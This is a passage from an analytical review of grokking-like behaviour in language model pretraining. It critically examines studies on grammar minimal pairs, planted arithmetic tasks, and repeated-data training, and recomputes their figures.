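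| Subject–verb agreement 1 | 383 | 617 | 500, 300, 400 | 3 of 3 |
| Subject–verb agreement 2 | 476 | 524 | 300, 900, not measurable | 2 of 2 |
| Irregular past participles | 234 | 766 | 500, 600, 500 | 3 of 3 |
| Raising with "there" | 254 | 681 | 500, 400, 400 | 3 of 3 |

The two subject–verb datasets test the same rule, one by changing the verb ("Paula references Robert" and "Paula reference Robert") and the other by changing the subject ("The students perform" and "The student perform"). The participle dataset contrasts forms such as "went" and "gone". The last dataset contrasts "There is soon to be a cat existing" with "There is willing to be a cat existing". Its two groups total 935 pairs instead of 1,000, and the paper does not explain the difference.

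To check whether group size alone could produce these lags, Muckatira and colleagues created 1,000 random splits for each dataset and run. Each had the same group sizes as the real split but assigned pairs to the groups at random. If c of the random splits have a lag at least as long as the real one, then

p = (c + 1) / (1,000 + 1)

A lag counted as significant if p was below 0.05. In all three runs on subject–verb agreement 1, p was 0.001, the lowest possible value, because no random split matched the real lag.

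The other two model sizes also generally learned the exposed pairs first. The 35-million-parameter model reached 80% on the unexposed pairs earlier than the 130-million-parameter model on most datasets. The researchers suggest that a smaller model has less room to store text and must find general patterns sooner. But they also trained the largest model at half the learning rate of the others, which could have slowed its learning regardless of capacity.

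### From 67 datasets to five

Muckatira and colleagues started with all 67 BLiMP datasets and removed those in which they could not measure a delay. They removed 19 because accuracy averaged at least 70% over steps 100 to 300, and 27 because it never reached 80%, which left 21. They then removed six in which the contrast spans the whole sentence, leaving 15. BLiMP's sentences are artificial and don't occur verbatim in C4, so the researchers could not sort the pairs in those six by exposure.

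The paper's counts do not add up from this point on. According to the text, four datasets had fewer than 100 exposed pairs, and in four more the unexposed pairs never reached 80%. That would leave seven datasets, but the paper describes six. Its table lists six datasets with too few exposed pairs instead of four. The table also includes a dataset on determiners and irregular nouns that is missing from the 21 candidates. Without that dataset, the counts of 67, 21, 15, 9 and 6 are consistent.

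Excluding datasets whose unexposed pairs never reached 80% accuracy may have removed some of the longest delays. Accuracy on these pairs peaked at 79.8% in one excluded dataset and at about 75% in two others. If the exposed pairs in these datasets passed 80% early, the delay was too long to measure within the run.

The last step, which kept a dataset only if its lag was significant in at least two runs, has the opposite effect. It excluded determiner–noun agreement 2. The researchers then report that exposed pairs "consistently" reach high accuracy first, but this had to be true of the final five datasets because they were selected for it. A fairer summary is that five of the six eligible datasets showed a lag, and that it was significant in 13 of 17 measurable runs. Chance would produce about one significant run, so the effect is real, but it concerns a small part of BLiMP.

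### When the model encountered the phrases

A pair counts as exposed even if its phrase first occurs after accuracy has risen, which is too late to explain the improvement. A phrase that occurs once, at a random point in the run, has a 5% chance of appearing in the first 100 steps and a 25% chance of appearing in the first 500.

The published numbers make it possible to date the improvement on exposed pairs. The paper gives the steps at which the unexposed pairs reached several thresholds in one run, without identifying the run. It has to be the first. For subject–verb agreement 2, it gives step 800 for the 80% threshold, but the lag in the second run was 900 steps, and in the third run the unexposed pairs never reached 80%. Subtracting the first run's lags gives the steps for the exposed pairs:

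| Dataset | Exposed pairs reach 80% | Unexposed pairs reach 70% | Unexposed pairs reach 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner–noun agreement 1 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Subject–verb agreement 1 | 100 | 600 | 600 |
| Subject–verb agreement 2 | 500 | 700 | 800 |
| Irregular past participles | 300 | 500 | 800 |
| Raising with "there" | 900 | 800 | 1,400 |

The exposed pairs in subject–verb agreement 1 had reached 80% by step 100, the first checkpoint, when the model had gone through about 5% of its training text. Its training loss was 7.59 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.0005 for the correct token. A model that predicts text this poorly can hardly have fitted hundreds of specific phrases, many of which it had probably not yet seen.

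A stricter split would count a phrase as exposed at a checkpoint only if it had already occurred in training. Muckatira and colleagues counted how many of the phrases had occurred by each checkpoint, so they could make this comparison without training new models.

### Common words and rare words

A language model learns early on which words are common, and this can be enough to answer many minimal pairs. Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, give the example of "combat", which occurs 102 times as often as "combats" in English Wikipedia. A model that knows only this will choose "combat" after every subject, which is right for plural subjects and wrong for singular ones. A correct phrase with the common form is also more likely to occur in the training text, so choosing the more common word should give the right answer more often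 in the exposed group than in the unexposed group. This could explain 80% accuracy at step 100.

Wei and colleagues measured the effect in BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. They tested it on grammatical but meaningless sentences in which only the subject determines the correct verb form. BERT's error rate was 2.2% when the correct form was at least 16 times as common as the incorrect one, and 62.5% when the incorrect form was at least 16 times as common.

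To show that frequency causes such errors, they removed every sentence containing any of 60 chosen verbs from the training text, then put back a set number of them. They trained a new model for each number, from 1 to 10,000 occurrences of each verb form. The error rate fell steadily as the number grew. A model needed roughly 10 to 100 examples of a verb to tell whether the form was singular or plural. In any run, common words reach that count earlier than rare ones, so accuracy on common words should rise first.

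The dataset without a lag fits this explanation. In determiner–noun agreement 2, the two sentences in a pair differ only in the determiner, such as "this" or "these". These determiners are all very common, and a general preference for one form of the noun affects both sentences equally. In the other five datasets, the word that changes is a noun, a verb or part of the predicate, and its frequency varies from pair to pair. If encounters with the exact phrase caused the lag, determiner–noun agreement 2 should show one too, since it tests the same rule as determiner–noun agreement 1 and has almost as many exposed pairs. This comparison is only suggestive because it rests on 117 unexposed pairs.

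A model can also score fairly well on some of these tests using only counts of short word sequences. Warstadt and colleagues tested one that used counts of sequences of up to five words, and it got 79.5% on irregular verb forms and 70.0% on determiner–noun agreement. A score of 80% therefore does not necessarily mean that a model has learned a rule.

In finished models, word frequency matters much less for grammar. White and Arase (2026), in *FreqBLiMP*, regenerated all 67 BLiMP datasets with words from three frequency bands. Words in the highest band occur at least about three times per million words, and those in the lowest at most about once per six million. Seven pretrained models with up to 72 billion parameters scored only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points lower on the lowest band than on the highest. Accuracy on agreement held up, but it fell on some contrasts that require knowledge of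 a particular verb. On one dataset about passive sentences, which tests whether a verb can take an object, the drop averaged 14 points. The bands are based on general word counts, not on the models' own training text.

*Lexical Popularity* (Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli, 2026) compared the words in test questions with those in pretraining data. Shared words helped mostly on tasks that involve using language rather than judging its form. Replacing words without changing the meaning showed that models also depend on familiar wording in grammar tests, though to a lesser extent. Muckatira and colleagues see this as consistent with a gap that narrows during training, but it is equally consistent with performance on rare words catching up.

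#### A split that controls for frequency

The random splits spread common words evenly over both groups, so they rule out group size as the cause of the lag, but not word frequency. Any property that affects accuracy and differs between exposed and unexposed pairs could produce a low p-value.

Matching exposed and unexposed pairs by word frequency would test whether exposure to the exact phrase matters. For every pair, researchers would count how often each word in the critical phrase occurs in the training text, including the correct and incorrect forms of the word that changes. They would match each unexposed pair with an exposed pair that has similar counts, and compare accuracy on the two groups at each checkpoint. To test significance, they would randomly swap the exposure labels within each match. If the lag remained, that would be evidence that encounters with the exact phrase matter,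 and if it disappeared, word frequency would be enough to explain it. There might be few good matches, however, since the unexposed pairs probably contain rarer words. Determiner–noun agreement 1 could yield at most 127 matches.

Researchers could avoid the shortage by changing the training data, as Wei and colleagues did. They could pick half of the exposed phrases at random, remove the sentences that contain them and retrain the model. The words in those phrases would still occur in other sentences, so their frequency would hardly change. The models are small and were trained on a single graphics card.

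### Changes inside the models

Muckatira and colleagues also looked for changes in the 60-million-parameter model between step 100 and the checkpoint at which accuracy on unexposed pairs reaches 80%. One measure, inspired by Morris and colleagues' work on memorization, is the code length of a grammatical critical phrase, which is the number of bits needed to encode the phrase using the model's probabilities. For example, a phrase of two tokens with probabilities of 1/8 and 1/32 takes 3 + 5 = 8 bits. For most of the five datasets, the code length of unexposed phrases fell mainly during this interval and changed little afterwards. The researchers take this, together with the rising accuracy, as a sign that the model was learning the grammatical pattern.

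The code length of almost any English phrase would probably follow a similar curve. The training loss fell from 7.59 nats at step 100 to 4.91 at step 600 and 4.00 at step 2,000, so about three quarters of the decline came by step 600. Without a comparison with phrases unrelated to the test, the drop in code length can't be attributed to grammar. The code length was also measured only for the grammatical phrases, so it does not show whether the model came to favor them over the ungrammatical ones.

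The concept vectors are more specific to grammar. When a network processes a sentence, it represents each token as a list of numbers, called a hidden state. For each exposed pair, the researchers subtracted the ungrammatical sentence's hidden state from the grammatical sentence's, and they averaged these differences to get a concept vector. They tested how well this vector separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in the unexposed pairs. Separation improved clearly for three datasets. Irregular participles were already separable early on. For subject–verb agreement 2, separation stayed close to chance even though the model eventually answered most of the unexposed pairs correctly.

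They also calculated the effective rank of the vectors, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the individual pairs' vectors vary. It is 2 if two directions carry equal weight and about 1.4 if one carries 90% and the other 10%. In all five datasets, the rank was higher after the unexposed pairs reached 80% than at step 100, although it fluctuated in between. The grammatical contrast therefore did not become concentrated in a few directions, as it might have if the model had replaced many stored cases with one compact rule.

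The last measure is attention. In the sketch example, the model needs information from "this" when it processes "sketch". In one head, the attention weight between such pairs of words rose by about 0.8 on average over the dataset. The largest increases in the other datasets were between about 0.35 and 0.63, mostly in later layers. Each figure is for the head with the largest increase out of 64, and attention fell in many others. The increases are still good evidence that the model developed a mechanism for agreement, but they don't show that it memorized phrases first, since a model that learned the rule without memorizing anything would need the same mechanism.

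### What the lag establishes

The result meets the third condition for grokking. Accuracy on unexposed pairs reached 80% after a measurable delay and peaked between 81% and 90%, depending on the dataset. Muckatira and colleagues call the delay an analogue of grokking and distinguish it from the prolonged gaps in small networks.

The second condition holds only in part. In the first run, the unexposed pairs of determiner–noun agreement 1 and of raising with "there" had already reached 70% by the time the exposed pairs reached 80%, so the model was not doing badly on them. The gap was probably wider in the other three datasets, where the unexposed pairs reached 70% at least 200 steps after the exposed pairs reached 80%.

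The researchers also acknowledge that an exact match is only a proxy for exposure. A model that has never seen "this sketch" may have seen "this book" and "this idea" thousands of times, so the unexposed pairs are new phrases that use familiar grammar. The researchers leave skills other than grammar to future work.

The study does not establish the first condition. The exposed pairs are artificial test sentences that share a phrase with the training text, and the model could choose the right sentence 80% of the time without having stored that phrase. The 60-million-parameter model did have enough capacity to store such phrases. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 216 million bits, nearly a fifth of what it would need to store its whole training text. But its training loss was still 4 nats at the end of the run, and a phrase usually has to appear repeatedly in the training text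 before a model memorizes it.

Code length could directly test whether the model memorized the exposed phrases, but it is reported only for the unexposed pairs. The test would compare exposed phrases with unexposed phrases of similar word frequency at the checkpoint where the exposed pairs reach 80%. Memorized phrases would have clearly shorter code lengths.

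## Arithmetic problems mixed into pretraining text

Muckatira and colleagues could only approximate which grammar questions their models had trained on. Researchers can create an exact split by inventing a task, mixing half of its examples into ordinary pretraining text and holding back the rest. In *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026), Huang and colleagues at Anthropic, Stanford and other institutions did this with two tasks, including modular addition. They report in a single sentence that some of their models grokked modular addition, but they don't publish the training and test curves that would show whether there was a delay.

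### The planted tasks

Each task uses 100 tokens picked at random from the vocabulary, and each token stands for a number from 0 to 99. An example consists of two of these tokens and an answer. In the comparison task, the answer shows whether the first number is smaller than the second. For instance, "address analyze pony" is a correct example because "pony" means true and "address" stands for a smaller number than "analyze". In modular addition, the answer is the token for the sum modulo 100, so the token for 30 follows the tokens for 60 and 70. A model can't solve either task from the words' meanings, because the numbers are unrelated to them.

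Each task has 100 × 100 = 10,000 possible examples. Huang and colleagues planted examples from one half and tested the models on the other half. To plant an example, they replaced the first four tokens of a training sequence with the example's three tokens and an end-of-document marker.

They trained five models from the OLMo family, which also includes OLMoE. They label the models 4M to 4B, but the actual parameter counts range from 7.0 million to 4.7 billion. The text came from Dolma, an open pretraining corpus, in the order OLMo's developers had used to train a 7-billion-parameter model. A full run had about 50,000 batches of 1,024 sequences. The comparison task used 4,096 tokens per sequence, so a full run contained about 210 billion tokens. The modular addition runs used 1,024 tokens per sequence, so 50,000 batches would contain about 52 billion.

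### How often each example came up

The number of planted examples ranged from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches. Each task had only 5,000 different examples to plant, so most runs repeated them. The table was calculated by assuming 50,000 batches and an even spread over the 5,000 examples.

| Planted examples | Total in the run | Appearances of each example | Batches between appearances |
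|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 per batch | 50 million | 10,000 | 5 |
| 100 per batch | 5 million | 1,000 | 50 |
| 10 per batch | 500,000 | 100 | 500 |
| 1 per batch | 50,000 | 10 | 5,000 |
| 1 every ten batches | 5,000 | 1 | none repeat on average |

With 1,000 planted examples per batch, the model sees each one thousands of times, as small networks do in the usual grokking experiments. The task resembles a rare skill in single-pass pretraining when only one example appears every ten batches. At this lower rate, more than a third of the 5,000 examples would never appear if the researchers drew them at random.

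The top of the frequency range is uncertain. Huang and colleagues also give a maximum of 7.8 × 10⁻³ examples per token, which would be about 8,000 per batch in the modular addition runs. But their method plants at most one example per sequence, which limits a batch to 1,024.

### Size matters most for rare tasks

Larger models learned the added tasks from less frequent examples than smaller models did. With 10 to 100 examples of the comparison task per batch, performance on the task improved with prediction of ordinary text in much the same way for models of every size. With one example per batch, the smaller models stopped improving on the task one after another, while the larger ones kept improving.

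The models learned more frequent tasks first. Huang and colleagues checked whether this held for two skills that occur naturally in Dolma. One is completing "it has increased from X to" with a number larger than X, and the other is adding two numbers below 100.

Lack of space for the examples themselves can't explain why small models failed. Memorizing 5,000 answers in modular addition takes 5,000 × log₂ 100 ≈ 33,000 bits, about 0.1% of what the smallest model could store at 3.6 bits per parameter. But the planted task has to share the model's capacity with billions of tokens of ordinary text. Marek, Cho and Qiu (2026) found in *Forgetting in Language Models* that models pretrained close to their capacity could not learn new material without overwriting what they had learned before.

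### How common tasks erase rare ones

Huang and colleagues looked for the cause in a much simpler network, in which 32 tasks share N hidden units. Task k comes up in proportion to 1/k², so the most common task supplies about 62% of the examples and the rarest about 0.06%. Each task consists of several features, and the strength of a feature is the amount of error that the network removes by learning it. The researchers prove that the best network with N units learns the N features with the highest utility:

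utility = frequency of the task × strength of the feature

A minor feature of a common task can therefore displace the main feature of a rare one. For example, a feature with a strength of 0.1 in a task that makes up 10% of the data has a utility of 0.01, twice that of a feature with a strength of 1 in a task that makes up 0.5%.

The same competition takes place from batch to batch:

1. A batch that contains the rare task moves the weights slightly toward a solution for it.
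2. The next batches contain only common tasks. A narrow network still makes large errors on these, so they produce large updates that undo the change.
3. When the rare task comes up again, the network starts almost from scratch.

A wide network avoids this loop because it learns the common tasks almost completely, and its updates for them become small. Huang and colleagues derive a limit on the size g of these updates:

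g ≤ 2 × √(s × r)

Here r is the error that remains on the common tasks, weighted by frequency, and s is the highest utility of any of their features. If r falls to a hundredth of its value, the limit on g falls to a tenth of its value. The change that a rare example caused is then more likely to last until the next rare example.

The simplest case has one hidden unit and two tasks. Let θ₀ be the small angle by which a rare example has turned the unit away from the common task. After G further updates on the common task, with learning rate η, the angle is approximately

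θ_G = θ₀ × e^(−2ηG)

With η = 0.001, about 82% of the angle remains after 100 updates and about 14% after 1,000.

### The same number of examples at longer intervals

To separate forgetting from frequency, Huang and colleagues withheld the rare task from the simple network for G batches and then added all the missing examples to one batch, so the total number of rare examples was the same for every G. With a gap of 1,280 batches, about 400 of the 512 examples in that batch came from the rare task. Networks of every width retained less of the rare task when the gap was longer, but retention fell far more steeply in narrow networks. A narrow network improved after each such batch and then fell back almost to zero, while a wide one kept enough of its improvement to improve further after the next such batch.

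They repeated this in OLMo models with the comparison task, planting N examples every N batches for N = 1, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The shorter gaps made almost no difference, but the longer ones left the models with a higher loss on the task. Some of this difference may come from the smaller number of updates rather than the gap itself. A hundred examples in one batch contribute to one update, while the same examples spread over a hundred batches contribute to a hundred. Optimizers such as Adam rescale each update, which prevents one batch from moving the weights a hundred times as far.

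The researchers also looked for interference directly, in the first-layer neurons that responded most strongly to the comparison task. They measured how closely the updates to these neurons matched the direction that would most improve the task, where a similarity of 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. In the 1B model, the similarity was about 0.08 for batches with planted examples and almost exactly 0 for ordinary text. In the 20M model, it was 0.10 for ordinary text alone, with a spread of 0.09. Ordinary text thus kept disturbing the neurons that the small model needed for the task.

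### Did the models grok modular addition?

The simple network can't show grokking, because Huang and colleagues generated new examples at every step. Between rare batches, it retains progress toward the general solution. Huang and colleagues nevertheless describe this as partial memorization and consider it a prerequisite for learning rare tasks. They also trained some of these networks for a million steps, ten times longer than usual, but a narrow network still did not learn the tasks it had not learned by step 100,000.

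The OLMo experiment has a fixed set of examples and a proper test set, so it could show grokking. For modular addition, the researchers write that "only larger models trained on higher frequency exhibit the grokking phenomena". The main results give one training loss and one test accuracy for each combination of model size and frequency, which can show that a model both fitted its training examples and generalized, but not which happened first. The paper doesn't report the step at which a model fitted its planted examples or the step at which it passed the test, so the length of any delay is unknown.

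The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills* goes beyond the published evidence in saying that the models first memorized modular addition and then suddenly found the principle, though this is a fair description of grokking in general. In their appendix, Huang and colleagues more cautiously call the results suggestive of grokking-like dynamics in practice, especially for rare tasks. Yet their one explicit claim is about the higher frequencies, at which each example recurs most often.

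The claim is still plausible. The arithmetic task has one correct answer for every pair of numbers, and when the problems appeared frequently in the text, the models saw each training example up to thousands of times. Song and Ye's larger networks, trained only on modular arithmetic, also memorized their examples before they generalized.

Measurements inside the models support the view that some of them learned a rule. Huang and colleagues searched the OLMo models for the circular patterns that Nanda and colleagues had found in small networks. They counted a pattern as present in a layer if it explained at least about 4% of the variation between the average internal states for different answers, which is twice the share each pattern would have if all were equally strong. Models with more of these patterns had higher test accuracy, and the patterns developed faster in larger models and at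 higher frequencies.

These measurements are useful because test accuracy alone could be misleading. Addition gives the same result in either order, so if the researchers split the 10,000 examples at random, about half of the test problems also appear in the training set with the numbers swapped (60 + 70 instead of 70 + 60). A model that memorized the training problems and ignored the order of the numbers could score about 50% on the test without having learned modular addition.

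Huang and colleagues measured the circular patterns at several checkpoints, so they could probably settle the question by testing the same checkpoints on all 10,000 problems. They would need to score mirrored problems separately. If accuracy on the planted and held-out halves rises together, modular addition would be another case of late skill learning, or of early learning at the highest frequencies.

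### A model that memorized arithmetic and never generalized

Training repeatedly on the same examples does not guarantee grokking. In *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) trained character-level transformers on single-digit addition and subtraction. They withheld 4 of the 200 problems (5 + 7, 7 + 5, 5 − 7 and 7 − 5) and trained repeatedly on the other 196. The smallest model, with about 1,460 parameters, solved the four withheld problems in all 40 attempts. Three larger models, with 5,260 to 10.6 million parameters, answered every training problem correctly but never solved the withheld ones. The larger models' reported accuracy of 98% covers all 200 problems.

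Barron and White then trained the largest model for 1.5 million steps instead of 30,000, and it still failed all 40 attempts. The model therefore met the first two conditions for grokking throughout the later part of the run but never met the third. Barron and White suggest that memorization may be a stable solution for large models rather than a stage before generalization.

The long run was a weak test of this, because its learning rate was only 10⁻⁶. Optimizers such as AdamW shrink the weights at each step by the learning rate times the weight decay, which was 0.1 here. Over 1.5 million steps, this shrinks the weights by at most 14%. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, measured how the delay depends on these settings in small networks trained with AdamW, mostly on modular arithmetic. Their formula is

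delay ≈ ln(V_mem / V*) / (2 × κ × η × λ)

where η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay, V_mem is the squared size of the weights when the network has memorized its examples, and V* is the squared size at which it generalizes. The correction factor κ was about 0.24 for one-layer transformers. On 26 runs that they had not used to set the constants, the predictions were off by 17.7% on average. Kim also found that the delay in modular addition grows in proportion to 1/(η × λ), although the theory behind that result doesn't cover AdamW.

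If the squared size of the weights in Barron and White's model had to fall only by half, the formula would give a delay of 0.69 / (2 × 0.24 × 10⁻⁷) ≈ 14 million steps, more than nine times the length of their run. The estimate is rough because Truong and colleagues tested only much smaller models and learning rates from 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻³.

The training set of 196 problems may also have been smaller than the critical dataset size that Varma and colleagues describe. The smallest model's success doesn't show that it had learned arithmetic. When Barron and White tested it on problems with numbers up to 19, excluding those with only single-digit numbers, it got 0% of the additions and 4.75% of the subtractions right.

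Barron and White also added 50 statements about capital cities to the arithmetic problems. The smallest model's accuracy then fell to 31% on addition and 39% on subtraction, and none of the models solved the withheld problems. The drop fits Huang and colleagues' account, in which tasks compete for a small model's weights. The two studies' findings on large models conflict, but their training setups were very different. Huang and colleagues' learning rate started at 3 × 10⁻⁴, 300 times the rate in Barron and White's long run. At the same weight decay, weights could shrink much further in a 50,000-step OLMo run than in Barron and White's 1.5 million steps.

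## Pretraining on the same text many times

Training a model repeatedly on a limited amount of ordinary text allows a test similar to Barron and White's with arithmetic. A model that sees the same 100 million tokens hundreds of times can fit them, and its validation loss, the loss on unseen text from the same source, shows whether it also generalizes. If grokking occurs, the validation loss will stay high or rise after the model has fitted its training text, and much later fall well below its earlier values.

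In models that predict the next token, validation loss usually falls for some epochs and then rises. Two studies found that it later fell again, but neither shows a model that memorized its text first and only then learned to predict new text.

### Repeating a small part of the text

Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained models on mostly unique text mixed with a small set of passages repeated many times. Every run had 100 billion tokens. In one series, 10% of these came from the repeated set, so a smaller set was repeated more often. For example, a set of 100 million tokens would be repeated 100 times, and a set of 10 million tokens 1,000 times.

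A few repeats did little damage, and so did a very large number. The damage was greatest in between. When 100 million tokens came up 100 times each, a model with 800 million parameters predicted unseen text almost as badly as one with 340 million. The researchers fitted two formulas to the edges of the harmful range, with N as the number of parameters:

lower edge ≈ 4.2 million × N^(−0.56) repeats

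upper edge ≈ 51 million × N^(−0.50) repeats

The harmful range is about 43 to 1,800 repeats for a model with 800 million parameters, and it starts at about 2 repeats for one with 175 billion, the size of GPT-3. Hernandez and colleagues add that the damage to models that large would probably be smaller than this suggests, because developers train them on more than 100 billion tokens.

Their explanation, which they present as a hypothesis, is that memorizing a small part of the text can lower the average training loss even if it makes the model worse at everything else. An 800-million-parameter model has a loss of about 2.0 nats, and a model half that size has about 2.2. Suppose the larger model memorizes the repeated 10% perfectly but becomes as bad as the smaller one on the remaining 90%. Its average loss is then

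0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

which is slightly better than 2.0. With few repeats, the model can't memorize the set. With very many, the set is so small that memorizing it takes up little of the model. At 3.6 bits per parameter, even the 100 million tokens would fill only about a tenth of the model's capacity, so a lack of storage space probably doesn't explain all of the damage.

Repetition did the most harm to copying. The researchers tested this with the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, repeated 11 times in a row. When only 3% of the training tokens came from the repeated set, some models copied no better than a model a third of their size, although their loss on ordinary unseen text was no worse than that of a model 15% smaller. Induction heads also got worse at finding earlier matches. One small model gave "ters" a probability below 4% after "Pot", where a model trained on unique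 text gave it more than 97%. Memorization weakened a general skill, as it did when Varma and colleagues reversed grokking.

#### A loss that falls, rises and falls again

In another series, 90% of the tokens came from the repeated set. For sets repeated between 100 and 10,000 times, the loss on unseen text fell, rose in the middle of training and then fell again. This happened within single runs, whereas Morris and colleagues found double descent across separate models. When 50% of the tokens came from the repeated set, the loss on unseen text in the most affected models had a long plateau instead of a rise. The rise or plateau came as the loss on the repeated text approached zero.

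This is the closest that pretraining on ordinary text has come to grokking. The first condition holds because the models had fitted specific passages. The second holds only in part, because the models learned to predict unseen text before they memorized the repeated set, and then lost some of that ability. The third holds, at least for the loss, which improved after a delay.

The recovery may also have come from new text. Even in the 90% runs, the model trained on 10 billion unique tokens, 11 to 1,100 times the size of the repeated set. Once the model had fitted the repeated set, that set would have had little further effect on the weights, and the unique text could have improved the model without any switch from memorizing to generalizing. A run that stopped adding new text when the loss peaked would show whether the repeated set alone can produce a recovery.

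### Repeating the whole corpus

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, repeated the entire training set. They trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 epochs, mostly on C4. They describe the worth of repeated text as effective data, the amount of fresh text that would lead to the same loss:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R / R*))

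Here U is the number of distinct tokens and R is the number of repetitions (epochs minus one). The constant R* determines how quickly repetition loses its value, and its fitted value is 15.39. The formula assumes each repetition is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. A formula of the same form, with a constant of 5.31, describes the shrinking value of extra parameters.

For a corpus of 100 million tokens, the formula gives the following:

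- **4 epochs (R = 3).** The effective data is 100 million × (1 + 15.39 × 0.177) ≈ 373 million tokens. The model has processed 400 million, so the repeated text is almost as good as new.
- **40 epochs (R = 39).** The effective data is 100 million × (1 + 15.39 × 0.921) ≈ 1.52 billion tokens, out of 4 billion processed.

Repeating 100 million tokens for any number of epochs can provide at most the equivalent of 16.39 × 100 million ≈ 1.64 billion tokens. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) also points out this ceiling. The data-dependent part of the full loss formula is 1,488 / D′^0.353, which is about 2.2 nats after one epoch, 1.4 after four and 0.86 after 40. With unlimited epochs it would be 0.84, so training beyond 40 epochs should barely lower the loss.

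The formula can't show whether grokking happens, because its predicted loss only falls or levels off. Muennighoff and colleagues left out most of the runs in which the loss rose with more training, arguing that developers can stop training before that happens.

#### What happened in the runs

Repeating text for up to about four epochs did almost no harm. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs had a validation loss only 0.5% higher than a model trained once on four times as much text. This doesn't conflict with the formula from Hernandez and colleagues, under which the harmful range starts at about 11 repeats for a model of that size.

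Benchmark scores fell as the number of epochs increased. The table shows models with 2.8 billion parameters, each trained on 55 billion tokens in total. The average covers 19 tests. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most plausible ending for a passage. Random guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100.

| Epochs | Distinct tokens | Average score | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 billion | 20.9 | 24.7 |
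| 4 | 14 billion | 20.6 | 24.3 |
| 14 | 4 billion | 19.2 | 22.8 |
| 44 | 1.25 billion | 14.1 | 16.7 |

Muennighoff and colleagues also found a late recovery. On 100 million tokens, models trained for 200 epochs had a higher loss on unseen text than models trained for fewer, but models trained for even longer had a lower loss than those trained for 200. Because each result comes from a separate model whose learning rate fell tenfold during its run, the comparison doesn't show that any one model got worse and then recovered. The best models had trained for roughly 20 to 60 epochs. The recovery seems to have undone some of the damage from overfitting without producing the large improvement that grokking would bring.

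A brief rise in validation loss can also look like the start of such a pattern. Galactica's developers stopped training the science language model, which had up to 120 billion parameters, after 4.25 epochs because validation loss had risen slightly at the start of the fifth. Muennighoff and colleagues saw similar rises when some of their larger models began a new epoch, but the loss soon resumed falling. These rises were small and short, and the models could already predict unseen text before they occurred.

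#### Degradation after 256 epochs

Xue, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *To Repeat or Not To Repeat*, trained T5, a model that fills in missing stretches of text, on about 134 million tokens for 256 epochs. They also trained the same model once on about 34 billion tokens, which is the same total amount of training. On unseen text, the model trained on repeated text predicted 61.7% of missing tokens correctly, compared with 64.6% for the model trained on fresh text. The repeated-text model was also worse at answering questions after fine-tuning.

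Larger models degraded more. On the smaller training set, the smallest model's accuracy mostly leveled off, while that of larger models fell. With a larger set of about 537 million tokens, training for 256 epochs no longer caused degradation. Xue and colleagues do not describe a later recovery in any of these runs.

The researchers also tested regularization. Dropout raised the accuracy of the repeated-text model from 61.7% to 62.9%. When they combined dropout with weight decay, the method most closely associated with grokking, training became unstable and the run failed. Dropout was less effective in a larger model with about 2.8 billion parameters. That model's accuracy still declined slightly late in training until they raised the dropout rate.

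### Autoregressive and diffusion models in 2025

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from the ones before it. Masked diffusion language models instead learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens, using the text on both sides. In 2025, three research groups trained models of one or both types on small amounts of text.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained autoregressive models on 200 million tokens of web text and looked for the best settings when computation is unlimited. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 autoregressive and 100 diffusion models on 25 to 100 million tokens of C4. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, also compared the two types, mostly on larger amounts of web text.

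| Runs | Distinct tokens | Parameters | Epochs | Regularization | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, autoregressive, standard settings | 200 million | 300 million | varied | Weight decay at the usual level, about 0.1 | Validation loss falls, then rises |
| Kim and colleagues, autoregressive, tuned settings | 200 million | 150 million to 1.4 billion | 8 or 16 | Weight decay of 0.8 to 3.2 | Lower validation loss, which keeps falling as models get larger |
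| Prabhudesai and colleagues, autoregressive | 100 million | 7 million to 2.5 billion | up to 800 | Weight decay of 0.1 | Best validation loss at 50 epochs, then worse |
| Prabhudesai and colleagues, diffusion | 100 million | 7 million to 2.5 billion | up to 800 | Weight decay of 0.1 | Best validation loss at 500 epochs |
| Ni and colleagues, autoregressive | 1 billion | 1 to 8 billion | 96 | No special measures | Gains stop after a few epochs, and larger models do worse |
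| Ni and colleagues, diffusion | 1 billion | 1 billion | 480 | No special measures | Benchmark scores show no clear sign of leveling off |

None of the autoregressive results shows the late improvement expected from grokking. Prabhudesai and colleagues report the loss at the end of each run, without early stopping, and find that it rises beyond a certain number of epochs. They report no later improvement. Kim and colleagues found that a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million under standard settings, even when they chose the number of epochs separately for each size.

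Stronger weight decay solved this problem in Kim and colleagues' runs. They varied the learning rate, weight decay and number of epochs together until no small change to any of them helped. The best weight decay for the larger models was more than 30 times the usual value. Validation loss then fell steadily with model size, following

loss = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is the number of parameters in billions. This shows that regularization prevents a large model from overfitting as badly, but it isn't evidence of a delay. The curve compares separate models of different sizes, and the best of them trained for only 8 or 16 epochs.

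Diffusion models benefit much more from repeated text than autoregressive models do. When Prabhudesai and colleagues fitted Muennighoff's formula to diffusion models, R* was about 500, compared with about 15 for autoregressive models. With these constants, 100 epochs are equivalent to about 91 epochs of fresh text for a diffusion model and about 16 for an autoregressive one. The diffusion models' validation loss kept falling throughout the available training, so there was no period of poor generalization to recover from.

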